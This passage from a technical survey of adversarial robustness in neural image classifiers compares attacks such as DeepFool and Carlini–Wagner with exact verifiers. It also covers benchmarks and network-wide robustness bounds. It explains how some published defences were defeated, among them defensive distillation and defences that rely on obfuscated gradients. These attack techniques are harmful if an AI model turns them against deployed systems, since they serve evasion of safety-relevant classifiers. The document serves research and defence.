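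DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the exact formula for linear classifiers. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest point where the approximation changes class, and repeats until the real network changes class. This usually took fewer than three steps. On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with more than 4 seconds for Szegedy and colleagues' method, and found somewhat smaller perturbations.

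In the example network, only the second ReLU is active in the linear approximation at (0, 0.5). The ℓ∞ version of DeepFool therefore moves to (0.75, 1.25), where class B scores exactly 2. Lengthening the perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary gives an upper bound of 0.765, above the true radius of 0.625. The method is greedy, and here it never raises x1 while lowering x2.

The point (0.75, 1.25) is a local minimum, because every other tie near it is farther from the input. A search that followed the decision boundary from there to the nearest tie, at (0.625, −0.125), would first have to pass through (1, 1), which is at distance 1 from the input. Random starting points help. About 22% of the points within 0.75 of the input lie where the first ReLU is active, and from there the slope of B's score leads towards the nearest tie. Ten random starts would all miss this region only about 8% of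 the time.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the idea of a penalty but based it on the scores instead of the probabilities. For ℓ2 they minimise

‖δ‖² + c·max(highest score of any other class − score of class t, 0).

The second term is positive while class t scores lower than the highest-scoring other class, and zero otherwise. They compared this penalty with six others on MNIST, using random target classes. The attack always succeeded with both the score-based penalty and cross-entropy loss, the usual choice in earlier work, but the average ℓ2 distance was 3.47 with the former and 4.35 with the latter. With three penalties based on probabilities, the attack succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the images.

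Carlini and Wagner trace the difference to the softmax function. The probability of class t is almost flat near the original image but steep near the adversarial example, where they measured an average loss slope about 500,000 times as large. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search should be reducing the distance from the original image. By contrast, the scores change almost linearly between the two points, so a single value of c can work throughout.

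Their method uses binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack still succeeds, and it starts from several random points to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. Rounding pixels to the 256 allowed brightness levels can undo a very small perturbation, so the program then adjusts single pixels until the image is adversarial again.

Newer methods adjust the distance during a single run instead of restarting for each value of c. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built one that keeps a current radius for each image. The radius shrinks after a step that produces an adversarial example and grows after one that does not, by smaller amounts as the run goes on. An attack designed for a fixed limit ε can also give an upper bound if one runs it at several limits and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

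### Bastani and colleagues' linear program

Bastani and colleagues obtain an upper bound by linear programming. The exact problem is intractable because it requires choosing between active and inactive for every ReLU, so they fix each ReLU in the state it has at the starting input. (Their paper's formula for this step swaps the outputs of the two states, evidently by mistake.) The remaining constraints are all linear, so a standard solver can find the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that satisfies them.

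They call this a convex restriction, in contrast to a relaxation. A relaxation gives a lower bound on r*, but a restriction leaves out some true behaviours of the network, so its minimum cannot be less than r*. For the example network at (0, 0.5), the program is to minimise t subject to

- −t ≤ x1 ≤ t and −t ≤ x2 − 0.5 ≤ t
- x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0
- x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and h2 = x1 + x2
- 2·h1 + h2 ≥ 2

The program returns 0.75, at the point (0.75, 1.25). The nearest tie is outside the permitted region because the first ReLU is active there. The same program would return the exact radius, 0.625, if it used the activation pattern of a known adversarial example, (0.7, −0.2), so the error comes entirely from the choice of pattern.

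To save time, Bastani and colleagues search only for adversarial examples in the class with the second-highest score. That class is not always the nearest one, so this shortcut can raise the bound further but never lower it. If no input with the starting pattern belongs to that class, the program has no solution and gives no bound.

They also start the solver with only the equalities, then add whichever inequalities its solution violates and solve again. In the example, the solver would first return the starting input, at distance 0, which violates the requirement that B catch up. Adding that requirement gives (0.75, 1.25), which satisfies the two inequalities that fix the activation pattern, so they don't have to be added. The final answer is the same as if all the constraints had been included from the start. On LeNet, a small convolutional network, this cut the time per image from more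 than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

Bastani and colleagues compared their method with Szegedy and colleagues' method on the MNIST test set. They measured the adversarial frequency, the share of images with a radius of at most 20 brightness steps out of 255. They then retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from one of the two methods, and evaluated each retrained network with both.

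| Network | Accuracy | Frequency, older search | Frequency, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the older search's examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

An attack can miss adversarial examples, but every one it finds is real, so each measured frequency is a lower bound on the true one. The older search therefore missed more than four fifths of the fragile images in the original network. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size, did even worse, finding one adversarial example in 10,000 images. The linear program searches only one activation pattern, but it probably did better than the unrestricted older search because it solves its narrower problem exactly, whereas the older search can stall. The older search also had to give the new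 class a small lead so that rounding would not undo the result.

The measured benefit of retraining depends on which search is used to find adversarial examples. When Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on the older search's examples, that same search found a quarter fewer fragile images, but the frequency measured with the linear program fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. The network had learned to resist one search and was hardly more robust in general. Retraining on the linear program's examples lowered both measurements, which is better evidence of general robustness, although the improvement was again larger when measured with the search that had supplied the training examples.

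Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained a CIFAR-10 network on fast gradient sign examples. The gain in robustness looked much larger when measured with the fast gradient sign method than with DeepFool. After the first round of retraining, the network was less robust when measured with DeepFool, but the cruder method did not detect the loss.

A high measured frequency is easier to interpret than a low one, because a better search could raise it but not lower it. Bastani and colleagues found a frequency of 61.5% for a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network with 91.31% accuracy, and the average distance among the fragile images was only 2.82 brightness steps. Retraining reduced the measured frequency slightly, to 59.6%.

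### Attacks compared with exact distances

On a small enough network, a complete verifier can show how far the distance found by an attack exceeds the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for Carlini and Wagner's attack, using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and an adversarially trained version of it. For each network and norm, they ran 90 searches, trying to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits. The attack supplied a first adversarial example, and the verifier, Reluplex, then narrowed the minimum distance to within 0.001 by binary search. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex finished.

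| Training | Norm | Finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the second row, which rests on only six searches, the attack's distance was usually close to the exact one, but the averages include some large errors. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target digit. These errors occurred because gradient descent got stuck in local minima. It found the exact solution after a small step towards it, but random steps did not help much. Random starts work well in the example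 network because the right region covers about a fifth of a two-dimensional box, but with 784 pixels the corresponding region can be far too small to hit by chance.

These errors barely affected the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ searches that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The factors are close because the attack's relative error was about the same on both networks, which may not be true for other kinds of training. In seven of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training reduced the exact distance, by 12.8% on average.

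The networks were tiny, and the attack may have done worst in the cases where the search did not finish. However, there is some support from a larger network, the convolutional MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified completely, where a strong attack had already found most of the images that were not robust.

### Benchmarks of minimum-norm attacks

Nobody knows the exact radii for most networks, so benchmarks compare attacks with one another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could make at most a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, the benchmark records the smallest distance any attack found, and an attack's "optimality" measures how close its own distances come to these minimums.

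Suppose the smallest known distances for three correctly classified images are 2, 4 and 6, and an attack finds 3, 4 and 8. The largest of the known distances, 6, serves as the limit. The smallest known distances fall below this limit by 4, 2 and 0, a total of 6. The attack's distances fall below it by 3, 2 and 0, a total of 5, where the 8 contributes 0 because it exceeds the limit. The attack's optimality is the ratio of these totals, 5/6, or 83%. The score would be the same if every attack had missed a closer adversarial example, so an optimality of 100% does not mean that an attack has found the true radius.

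The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 was a version of projected gradient descent (APGD) that tries several target classes, which scored 97.6%. The best ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks scored about 93%. DeepFool, once the most accurate method available, scored 40.6% in ℓ2 with its better implementation, although it used only about a quarter of the permitted passes. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 62.5% in ℓ∞, among the five worst. Its original ℓ2 version ran up to 20 searches of 10,000 steps each, so a limit of 2,000 passes probably puts it at a disadvantage.

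The same attack could also perform very differently in different software libraries. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ1, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues ran every attack with its default settings, as many users would, and ART restarts the attack five times by default instead of once. The extra restarts used up the passes before the program had tried small distances. Measuring robustness with the ART version would have given much larger distances for the same networks.

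No attack found the smallest distance on every image, so it is worth running several and keeping the smallest result for each image. Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks to use this way. They chose how many passes to give each attack using 17 networks, then tested the choice on 13 others. The usual standard, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence at one fixed perturbation limit. With 12,000 passes per image, the new sets matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. Optimality is again measured against the best result from a pool of attacks, so the true radii may be smaller.

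### Misleading gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. A network can have useless gradients and still have adversarial examples close by. For instance, multiplying both of the example network's scores by 100 changes no decision, so the radius remains 0.625. But at (0, 0.5) the margin is now 150, and the probability of class B is about 10⁻⁶⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If an attack follows the gradient of the probabilities, that gradient is computed as zero and the attack doesn't move from its starting point.

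Defensive distillation, a method from the mid-2010s, protected networks in much this way. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, using a softened softmax during training. In its developers' tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain that an unmodified attack fails because distillation enlarges the inputs to the softmax. They scaled these inputs back down, made two other small changes, and got the network to assign the wrong class they had chosen to 96.4% of MNIST images. Their score-based attack later succeeded on every image.

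Athalye and colleagues call such effects obfuscated gradients when they result from the design of a defence. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Goodfellow also used rounding to defeat CLEVER. Other defences add randomness, which makes the gradient from a single run unreliable, or pass the input through a network so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

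An attacker can work around each of these. If a preprocessing step barely alters the image, the attacker runs it forwards as usual but computes the gradient as if the step changed nothing. If there is randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the processing is repeated, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables, so that the search doesn't have to go through the long computation.

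They tried these remedies on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine were presented as robust against an attacker who knows the whole network, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when each defence was used on its own, and defeated the seventh partially. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

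Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients may be misleading an attack:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one that has it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

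Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs of gradient obfuscation as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned. The signs can also appear for other reasons. For example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get the fast gradient sign method to fool some ordinary networks on every image, however large the step, because a single straight step is a poor way to search for adversarial examples.

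A complete verifier doesn't follow gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect its result. Carlini and colleagues' small experiment is valuable mainly because it used such a verifier to prove that adversarial training had moved the nearest adversarial examples farther away on average, instead of only making them harder for attacks to find.

### Reporting the gap between attack and certificate

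The most informative report for a single input gives a certified radius and the distance to the closest known adversarial example, both in the same norm. For the example network, the triangle relaxation certifies a radius of 0.5 and Bastani and colleagues' linear program gives an upper bound of 0.75, so the true radius lies between these values.

For a test set, each image gets its own pair of bounds. Suppose five images have these bounds, in brightness steps:

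| Image | Certified radius | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 26 |
| 4 | 22 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 |

At a threshold of 20, the first two images are certainly fragile, the last two are certainly robust, and the third is undecided, so the adversarial frequency is between 40% and 60%. Reporting only the 40% found by the attack would count the undecided image as robust.

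The adversarial severity, the average radius of the fragile images, is harder to bound. The average attack distance for the first two images is 6.5, but the true severity could be as low as 4, or as high as 11 if the third image is fragile with a radius of 20. A better attack can raise the measured severity by finding extra examples farther away. This probably explains why Bastani and colleagues measured a higher severity on the original LeNet with the linear program (12.4) than with the older search (11.9).

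Averages over successful attacks have a similar flaw. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the most difficult class for each image, one probability-based penalty gave an average distance of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for their preferred one. The lower average is misleading because that penalty succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones, while the preferred penalty succeeded on all of them. Any average distance therefore needs to be reported with the success rate. The attack's settings, such as the number of steps and restarts, also need to be reported because they can change the result as much as the network does.

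Robust accuracy at a single threshold ε can also mislead. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by robust accuracy in ℓ2, and 17 of them moved by at least five places when ε changed. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε. A second curve for the certified share would show the gap between the two measures at every threshold. One network is provably more robust than another at a given ε only if its certified share exceeds the share of images on which the other survives the attack.

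Where researchers know the exact radius, it has usually been closer to the attack's distance than to the certificate. The distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack was typically about 12% above the true radius in ℓ∞, whereas the best ℓ∞ lower bound that Tjeng and colleagues checked was less than half the true radius. A wide gap between attack and certificate on an ordinary network is therefore more likely to come from a loose certificate than from a poor attack. This does not hold for a network with misleading gradients, where the attack's distance can be many times the true radius.

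## One resilience bound for the whole network

An attack and a certificate bound the robustness radius of a single input. An engineer choosing a sensor doesn't know which inputs it will deliver, and needs a number that holds for all of them. That number would be the smallest radius of any input, which is zero for every classifier that has continuous inputs and predicts more than one class, because the radius shrinks to zero towards the decision boundary. In the example network, class A beats class B by only 0.01 at (0, 1.99), and the ℓ1 radius there is 0.01. At (0, 1.999) it is 0.001. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls robustness at every input unsatisfiable for any non-trivial classifier. The usual remedy is to leave out the inputs that the network classifies with little confidence.

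### A bound for confident inputs

Cheng and colleagues' bound for class m, written Φ_m, has two parameters, α and k. It covers only inputs for which class m is at least α times as probable as every other class, where the confidence ratio α is at least 1. A perturbation counts as harmful if it makes at least k other classes at least as probable as m, where k is a whole number. Φ_m is the largest value for which no perturbation with an ℓ1 size below Φ_m is harmful for any covered input.

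With k = 1, no other class may catch up with m, so Φ_m is the smallest ℓ1 robustness radius among the inputs that count. Setting α = 1 includes the inputs on the decision boundary again, and the bound falls back to zero. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a larger k also helps to avoid this. That works only if no input ties m with k other classes for the top score, and such inputs probably exist when images have hundreds of pixels.

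Each class has its own Φ_m, and the bound for the whole network, Ξ, is the smallest of them. If three classes have bounds of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1, the network's bound is 0.3.

To compute Φ_m, one can extend the mixed-integer program for a single input. The original input a is now unknown as well, so the program contains two copies of the network with the same weights. One copy computes the scores for a, and the other computes them for a + δ. The program minimises the ℓ1 size of δ subject to these conditions:

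- in the first copy, score of m ≥ ln α + score of j for every other class j
- in the second copy, at least k other classes score at least as high as m
- in both copies, the big-M constraints hold for every ReLU

The second copy doubles the number of binary variables, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 4ⁿ settings of these variables instead of 2ⁿ. The input a can also lie anywhere in the input space, so few ReLUs are certain to stay active or inactive.

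### The bound for the example network

For class A with k = 1, an input counts if A leads by at least ln α, which means that B scores at most 2 − ln α. A harmful perturbation has to raise B's score to 2, an increase of at least ln α. When both ReLUs are active, B's score is 3·x1 − x2, so an ℓ1 perturbation can raise it by at most 3 per unit. Under the other activation patterns, it can rise by at most 2 per unit. Therefore, no perturbation smaller than (ln α)/3 can be harmful.

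This limit is exact. At x1 = (2 − ln α)/3 and x2 = 0, B scores 2 − ln α, and raising x1 by (ln α)/3 produces a tie. Hence

Φ_A = (ln α)/3,

which is 0.231 at α = 2. The same argument in reverse gives the same value for class B, so 0.231 is also the bound for the whole network.

The formula for class A holds only up to α = e², or about 7.39. B's score is never negative, so A never leads by more than 2, and no input qualifies when α is above this value. The program then has no solution, which doesn't indicate how resilient the network is.

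A network-wide bound can be much smaller than the radius of a typical input. At (0, 0.5), class A leads by 1.5, so the bound covers this input for every α up to e^1.5, or about 4.48. At that α the bound is 0.5, but the input's own ℓ1 radius is 0.833. The bound is lower because it must also hold at (0.167, 0), where A has the same lead but the radius is only 0.5.

### The bounds that Cheng and colleagues computed

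Cheng and colleagues computed exact values of Φ_m for small networks that make control decisions. One uses 27 sensor readings to steer an agent in a simple game. The others choose manoeuvres for a car on a simulated highway. The solver ran on 12 threads for the game network and 360 for the highway networks.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Class | α | Φ_m | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
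| Game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.154 | 0.4 |
| Game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.301 | 0.3 |
| Game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.767 | 0.1 |
| Game | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.273 | 0.1 |
| Game | 27 | 15 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.690 | 1.5 |
| Highway | 30 | 70 | 0 | 4.02 | 11.35 | 421.6 |
| Highway | 30 | 70 | 3 | 78.03 | 69.91 | 86.4 |
| Highway | 45 | 70 | 2 | 13.53 | 7.62 | 124.5 |
| Highway | 60 | 70 | 2 | 2.27 | 0.81 | 2,246.8 |

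The bound grows with α because a higher α leaves fewer inputs to protect. In the example network it grows in proportion to ln α. For class 0 of the game it grows faster, with Φ_m / ln α rising from 1.6 at α = 1.1 to 2.4 at α = 1.7. This is probably because a perturbation that overturns a larger lead crosses several activation patterns, and the scores don't change at the steepest rate in all of them.

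A high α also makes the problem easier to solve, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes depends on this. They can find the highest possible α with a simpler program and then choose a value close to it, but the bound then covers only the network's most confident decisions. The highway network with the lowest α took 37 minutes on 360 threads, despite having only 70 hidden neurons.

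The values are hard to compare. The bounds of 69.91 at α = 78 and 0.81 at α = 2.27 apply to very different sets of inputs, and an ℓ1 total means little without the range of each sensor reading. No network has a value for every class at the same α, so the table contains no Ξ. It also contains no MNIST network, although the paper uses MNIST digits to explain the definition.

### What k = 2 and α = 25 guarantee

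The experiments used k = 2, so the values in the table do not guarantee that the decision stays the same. Inside the bound, one other class may score higher than m, as long as a second one doesn't reach m's score too.

The choice of k can greatly affect the bound. Suppose the example network has a third class, C, with a constant score of 0. At α = 2, a perturbation of 0.231 can change the decision from A to B. But C can never reach A's score of 2, so with k = 2 the program for class A has no solution and no perturbation counts as harmful. A system that acts only on the top class needs the bound for k = 1.

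The minimum class probability that α guarantees depends on the number of classes. If class m is at least α times as probable as each of the n − 1 others, its probability is at least α/(α + n − 1). Cheng and colleagues remark that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs whose class has a probability above 0.95. This is true for two classes, where the minimum is 25/26, or about 0.96, but for ten digits the minimum is 25/34, or about 0.74. Raising it to 0.95 for ten digits would require α = 171.

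Conversely, if m has a probability above τ, every other class has less than 1 − τ, so m is more than τ/(1 − τ) times as probable as any of them. Athavale and colleagues use this to turn a probability threshold into a linear condition on the scores. A bound computed at α = 19 therefore covers every input classified with a probability above 0.95, however many classes there are. The bound may be lower than necessary, because it also covers some inputs classified with a lower probability.

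### Finding the confidence that makes a perturbation harmless

Φ_m is the perturbation that the network can absorb at a fixed confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, instead fix the perturbation and compute the smallest margin at which every prediction of a class is safe from it. Both approaches describe the same trade-off, since a margin of ln α corresponds to a probability ratio of α. In the example network, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 can raise B's score by at most 0.4, so every prediction of A with a margin above 0.4 is safe, but some predictions with a margin of exactly 0.4 are not.

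Their verifier, VHAGaR, also puts two copies of the network into a mixed-integer program. Solvers cannot handle a condition that must hold "for every input", so VHAGaR looks for the largest margin at which some permitted perturbation can still change the classification. The required margin is just above this value. Stopping the solver early still gives valid lower and upper bounds.

VHAGaR reduces the search by finding neurons whose values in the two copies must be related. For example, if the perturbation blackens one square of the image, a neuron that receives nothing from that square has the same value in both copies, so they can share its binary variable. VHAGaR also runs an attack before the main search. Since no image is given, the attack starts from 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins and adjusts both the inputs and their perturbations to find a confident prediction that it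 can still overturn. The solver uses the best result as its first lower bound and the ReLU states common to most of the results as hints.

With these additions, VHAGaR took about a minute to find the exact answer for a 550-neuron network when the perturbation was a black 3 × 3 square at the centre of the image. The answer was 9% of the largest margin that any input can have. Without the additions, the same program had only narrowed the answer to between 4% and 24% after three hours.

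Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons, allowing three hours for each pair of original and new class. The perturbations included ℓ∞ changes, brightness changes, black squares, shifts and rotations. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds on the margin was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, which they extended with a binary search. VHAGaR was also about 131 times faster. In every published result, Marabou's average upper bound was higher than the largest margin that any input can have, so it had not proved any prediction safe. Its gap therefore mainly shows how far it was from a useful answer, and is a poor measure of its precision.

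### Other network-wide properties

With k = 1, any change of class counts as harmful, even if the network is very unsure of the new class. Athavale and colleagues consider this too strict for systems that reject uncertain predictions or refer them to a person. Their symmetric property forbids only a change from one confident prediction to a different confident one. In the example network with α = 2, B's score would have to rise from 2 − 0.693 to 2 + 0.693, so the bound doubles from 0.231 to 0.462. This larger bound is useful only if the system rejects the uncertain predictions in between.

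Their tool, TwoSafe, passes pairs of nearby inputs through the network together and bounds the difference between them at each neuron, instead of using a mixed-integer program. This gives a tighter result than bounding the two inputs separately and subtracting. If the result is still too loose for a proof, TwoSafe splits the set of pairs and repeats the analysis. The earlier tool for this type of property could handle at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled an ACAS Xu network with 300 and a network with 500 that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values.

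Proofs were again faster at higher confidence thresholds. On the ACAS Xu network, with changes of up to 0.001 per input, TwoSafe took 182 seconds to prove that predictions with a probability above 0.99 never change class. At a threshold of 0.7 it took 6,742 seconds, and at 0.6 it exceeded the two-hour limit. It did prove the symmetric property at 0.6, in 6,914 seconds. A change of 0.001 is small for inputs scaled between −1 and 1, and the ACAS Xu proofs cover only one box of flight conditions. On the activity network, with changes of 0.01, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.9 but found a counterexample at 0.6.

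*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another property, which needs no confidence condition: an output must change by at most δ whenever no input value changes by more than ε. Because scores vary continuously, this property can hold even on a decision boundary. It suits networks whose output is a quantity, such as the controller of an adaptive cruise control system. The paper's verifier, SABRE, compares two inputs and splits cases by which of them gives a neuron the higher value, instead of by whether one ReLU is active.

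Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that such a bound does not determine whether the class changes. However, if no score can change by more than δ, the margin can fall by at most 2δ, so every prediction with a larger margin keeps its class. The margin actually needed may be much smaller, because the two scores being compared may never change by δ in opposite directions at once.

### Inputs that never occur

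All these bounds cover every possible combination of input values, and most combinations of pixel values look like noise. A network may classify some of these noise images with high confidence and still change its decision after a tiny perturbation. One such image is enough to lower Φ_m or raise the margin that VHAGaR requires, even if the image would never occur in practice.

The table gives margins from the results of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, as percentages of the largest margin that any input can have, averaged over classes. "Required" is VHAGaR's range for the margin that makes a prediction safe. "Overturned in data" is their estimate of the largest margin at which the perturbation overturns a prediction, among 70,000 images from the data set. "Highest in data" is the margin of the image classified most confidently there.

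| MNIST network | Perturbation | Required | Overturned in data | Highest in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, adversarial training | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 26% | 73% |
| 100 neurons, adversarial training | ℓ∞, up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 42% | 73% |
| 550 neurons | ℓ∞, up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 18% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 11% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 0% | 30% |
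| 2,077 neurons | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | 25% | 12% | 42% |

The corners of MNIST images are almost always black already, so blackening a corner square rarely changes a real digit. The required margin is still 9%, because the bound also covers images with bright corners.

In three of the six rows, the required margin is higher than that of the most confident real image, so the guarantee typically applies to no image in the data set. One of these rows is the small rotation. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high bounds for small rotations and shifts counterintuitive. A plausible explanation is that the worst images contain fine patterns, in which even a slight movement changes most of the pixels.

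They defend the wide scope by arguing that nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images. A bound over all inputs also holds for the meaningful ones. The objection is therefore about usefulness, because a safe result applies to real inputs but a poor result may reveal nothing about them.

### Learning which inputs are likely

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner) replaces the confidence condition with a condition on how likely an input is. This can also prevent a bound of zero, if no decision boundary crosses the likely region. Suppose the example network only receives inputs with x1 between −0.2 and 0.2 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. All of these belong to class A, and the smallest ℓ1 radius among them is 0.3, at (0.2, −0.5), so the bound is positive without α.

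For images, a second network has to learn where the likely region is. VeriFlow uses a flow, an invertible network that turns lists of random numbers into images like those in the training data. Its flow is piecewise linear, so a verifier for ReLU networks can process it together with the classifier. The flow also scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most probable lists produce exactly the images to which the flow assigns the highest probability. If the random numbers are drawn from a suitable distribution, these lists form a region that linear constraints can describe. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives each image generated from this region the same class as every image within ε of it.

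Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on MNIST zeros with a small classifier that was 91% accurate. At ε = 0.001, Marabou took 3.7 seconds to prove the property for the whole region it examined, about as long as verifying 170 single images. However, Marabou behaved erratically when combining the two networks, so they restricted the test to a box containing less than 1% of the intended region. The experiment shows that the method can run, but not that the classifier is robust on all likely zeros.

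The guarantee also depends on the region the flow learns. In statistical tests, this region appeared to cover the real digits well but probably included some unrealistic images too. Including them is fairly harmless because a proof then covers more than it needs to, although a counterexample may be meaningless if it is one of the unrealistic images. Leaving out real digits would be worse, since the proof would not apply to them.

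### Guarantees from a sample

One can also measure the radius on a large random sample of realistic inputs and accept a small chance of exceptions. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) record the robustness radius of each sampled input and the probability the network gives its predicted class. For any confidence level κ, they take the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. This gives a curve of radius against confidence, like Φ_m as a function of α, but for inputs drawn from the data.

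Call an input bad if its confidence is at least κ but its radius is below ρ. The guarantee relies on sampling enough inputs that, if at least 0.01% of the data were bad, the sample would almost certainly include a bad input. For a single pair of κ and ρ fixed in advance, about 46,000 inputs would be enough for 99% certainty. Blohm and colleagues need 989,534 because they want a guarantee for all pairs at once. This number does not depend on image size, the number of classes or the network, because on a plot of radius against confidence, the bad inputs for any pair lie in a region of the same shape, a quarter of the plane.

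A guarantee about confident inputs alone requires dividing by their share of the data. If at least 1% of inputs have a confidence of κ or more, the guarantee is that fewer than 1% of those inputs (0.01% divided by 1%) have a radius below the curve. The curve stops at confidence levels too rare in the sample to support this division.

The method can handle far larger networks than VHAGaR or TwoSafe. Blohm and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with about 9.5 million parameters, which took 39 minutes for the ordinarily trained version and about five hours for the adversarially trained one. They then checked the curves on unseen test images, and the guarantee held in 211 of 230 runs.

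For the CIFAR-10 networks, however, they measured each radius with an attack, so the guarantee covers the distance to the adversarial examples the attack finds, not the true radius. On MNIST they also used a verifier that computes certified radii, with a smaller sample of 31,635 images and a weaker guarantee that allows up to 5% exceptions. These results bound the true radius from below. The largest MNIST network, with about 1.7 million parameters, took about four hours.

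The sample must also represent the inputs the network will receive. Blohm and colleagues had too few images, so they added random noise to the ones they had, and they suspect this explains some of the 19 disagreements. They also proved how the guarantee weakens when the sample comes from a slightly different distribution. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the two distributions, the permitted share of exceptions rises from ε/p to (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ), where ε is the 0.01% and p is the 1% from above. With Λ = 0.1%, the share rises from 1% to about 12%. With Λ = 0.5%, it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the exceptions.

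## How the radius varies across inputs, classes and trained copies of a network

A test set gives a radius for every input, but most papers report only robust accuracy at a single ε, which hides how far the radii lie from it. Suppose two networks classify the same five images correctly, with these radii in brightness steps:

| Network | Radii | Robust at ε = 4 | Robust at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
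| P | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 1, 2, 9, 12, 15 | 60% | 60% |

P looks much better than Q at 4 but much worse at 8. Both results are correct, so a user who doesn't know how large the perturbations will be needs the whole list of radii.

Which of two real networks is more robust can also depend on the perturbation size ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several published CIFAR-10 classifiers. At ε = 1/255, an adversarially trained network failed on 38% of the images and a network trained for provable bounds failed on 43%. At ε = 8/255 the order reversed, with the adversarially trained network failing on 92% and the other on 73%. Of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single ε.

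Risse and colleagues plot the share of failures against ε, which can also reveal that a network has been fitted to the benchmark. For one MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1, the curve bent at about 0.1, possibly because training had pushed the decision boundary just past the distance at which it would be tested.

### Certified radii of twelve MNIST networks

Those curves were computed using attacks, which may miss adversarial examples. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used complete verifiers instead. They call the radius of an input its critical epsilon and the spread of these values over many inputs a robustness distribution.

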